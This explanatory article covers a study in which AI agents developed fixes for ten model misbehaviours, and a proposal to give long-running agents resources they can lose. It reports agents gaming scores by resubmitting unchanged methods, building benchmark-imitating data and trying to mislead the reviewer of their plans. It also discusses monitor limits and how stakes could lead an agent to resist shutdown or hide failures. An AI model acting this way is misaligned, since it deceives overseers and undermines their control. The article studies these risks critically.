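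The agents improved the scores on all ten failures. For every failure, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The treated models also did better in nearly all tests with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents new situations to provoke bad behaviour in another. When an agent worked on only one benchmark, its improvement did not carry over to other tests, which supports using several measures at once.

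The unseen benchmarks were not completely independent, because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose ones that tested the same underlying failure. For power seeking, they used other games from a benchmark the agents were already working on. Success on the unseen benchmarks shows that the methods did more than fit particular questions, but it gives little information about failures that nobody thought to test.

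### What the scores left out

Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if it caused a clear fall in knowledge, mathematics or the ability to follow instructions. On all ten failures, the method they chose lowered the score for following instructions, and on five of them it did so by 9.5 to 12 points, although Anthropic's summary of the study said that the fixes did not degrade the models' other abilities.

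None of the ten falls was statistically significant by itself, because the test had only 200 questions and could miss a drop of up to roughly 11 to 13 points. If the results were independent, ten falls out of ten would happen by chance only about once in a thousand times. They weren't fully independent, since several failures shared the same small model and all used the same questions, but the pattern still suggests a real drop.

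Some of the decline in instruction-following could come from models refusing harmless requests. The main runs can't show whether it did, because their checks for side effects didn't cover such refusals. In later runs on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made these refusals more common. That safeguard is especially sensible for the jailbreak tests, where a model can do well by refusing more of everything.

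One of those later runs involved a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and raised its score on a Petri test of all ten failures to 65 percent. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72 percent. But the agent was trying to improve the Petri score, so the result is weaker evidence of general safety than the Petri results in the main study, which the agents had not been trying to improve.

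Anthropic has acknowledged a similar gap in tests of its own models, writing in an assessment of cybersecurity incidents that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misbehaviour this severe. It has since added tests for that behaviour, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the rules. The new test should help with this kind of failure, but the company wrote it only after the harm had occurred and it knew what to look for.

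### Comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety research to propose methods. Each had up to eight hours, and they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic says the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20 percent.

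The contest favored the agents because people had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and could learn from each result. Picking the best of many noisy scores also exaggerates success. If 150 methods were equally good, the top-scoring one would look better than it was by about 2.6 times the typical measurement error. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

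An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher, so a company can afford to have agents try far more methods. In another test, agents started from a human idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, but people had chosen the failures and benchmarks for both, so the test doesn't show that agents can manage without human judgement.

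### How the agents tried to exploit the score

Chen and colleagues used an AI monitor to look for cheating in the records of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' written reasoning. It confirmed 39 cases, or 2.4 percent of the methods. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in case random variation gave it a higher score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, agents created training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight they tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their plans. Some cases involved more than one of these behaviors.

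Only one of these methods reached the top three for its failure, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. The researchers excluded the confirmed cases and reported none of them as a winning method. The safeguards therefore seem to have kept cheating from determining the main results.

The true rate of cheating could be higher than 2.4 percent, because the monitor used the same model as the agents and might have missed the same things. Chen and colleagues also warn that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection. Penalizing agents in training for the cheating a monitor detects can teach them to hide it, much as tying pay to injury counts can suppress injury reports.

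Random re-checks would deal with the most common trick, which is repeating a test until a lucky run gives a high score. The researchers could score the leading methods again on fresh questions and use only the second result. An agent would then gain nothing by repeating the first test.

### Agents with something to lose

Some researchers want to give AI agents more resources or authority for good work and take some away for bad work. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) proposes such a system for personal assistants that run for months. An agent would earn computing credits for verified results, gain permission to do more as its record improved, and risk losing its memory and position if it did badly.

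Su distinguishes these stakes from merely telling an agent about a bonus. In an experiment with two language models and 60 office tasks, such as finding a time for a meeting, some instructions said that the agent's bonus and continued employment depended on success. Without extra resources, the models succeeded on 90 percent of tasks with neutral instructions and 87 percent with instructions that mentioned these incentives. That difference could easily be chance, and 60 tasks are too few to rule out a modest effect, but there was no sign of a large one.

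Success rose to 100 percent when Su assigned the valuable tasks to a stronger model and gave every task outside checks and a second attempt. This cost nearly five times as much. The improvement is weak evidence that incentives work, because no agent earned the extra resources through good work. A stronger model with a second attempt would likely do better even if it couldn't respond to incentives.

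Giving an agent something lasting to lose could also make it harder to control. Suppose an agent gains one credit by doing a task carelessly, but doing so raises the chance that its owner shuts it down from 5 to 25 percent. Careful work is worthwhile for the agent only if continued operation is worth at least five credits to it. But then it would also gain by spending up to five credits to prevent a shutdown that was otherwise certain, perhaps by hiding a failure.

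Su warns in general terms that anything that makes continued operation valuable to an agent also gives it something to lose from shutdown, and that a capable agent may learn to protect itself. The warning applies if training or planning leads the agent to act as if future credits matter, even if it has no feelings or fear of death. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raised a related problem in 2018, suggesting that a powerful agent might have to be "bought out" before it would accept a new reward.

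Su's safeguards are to give new agents little authority, check their work in several independent ways, never base their rewards on their own reports, and make it easy for the owner to reset them. These would limit the damage an agent could do, but making resets easy doesn't remove an agent's reason to avoid them. Su says the scheme should come with a separate requirement that agents accept correction.

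Better checks would allow smaller stakes. If carelessness raised the chance of shutdown by 50 percentage points instead of 20, continued operation would need to be worth only two credits. An owner could also leave out the rewards for long service. When Su removed them from a simulation of 3,000 tasks, the return on resources fell by only 0.1 percent. Su explains that the immediate rewards in this simulation were already strong enough, so rewards for long service might matter more where checking is weaker. But an agent could also hide a failure most easily there.

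The most dangerous way to judge an agent on safety would be to let it write the incident log when a reported incident could get it shut down. Its owner could store the log where the agent can't change it, and let the agent keep its credits when it promptly reports its own mistakes.
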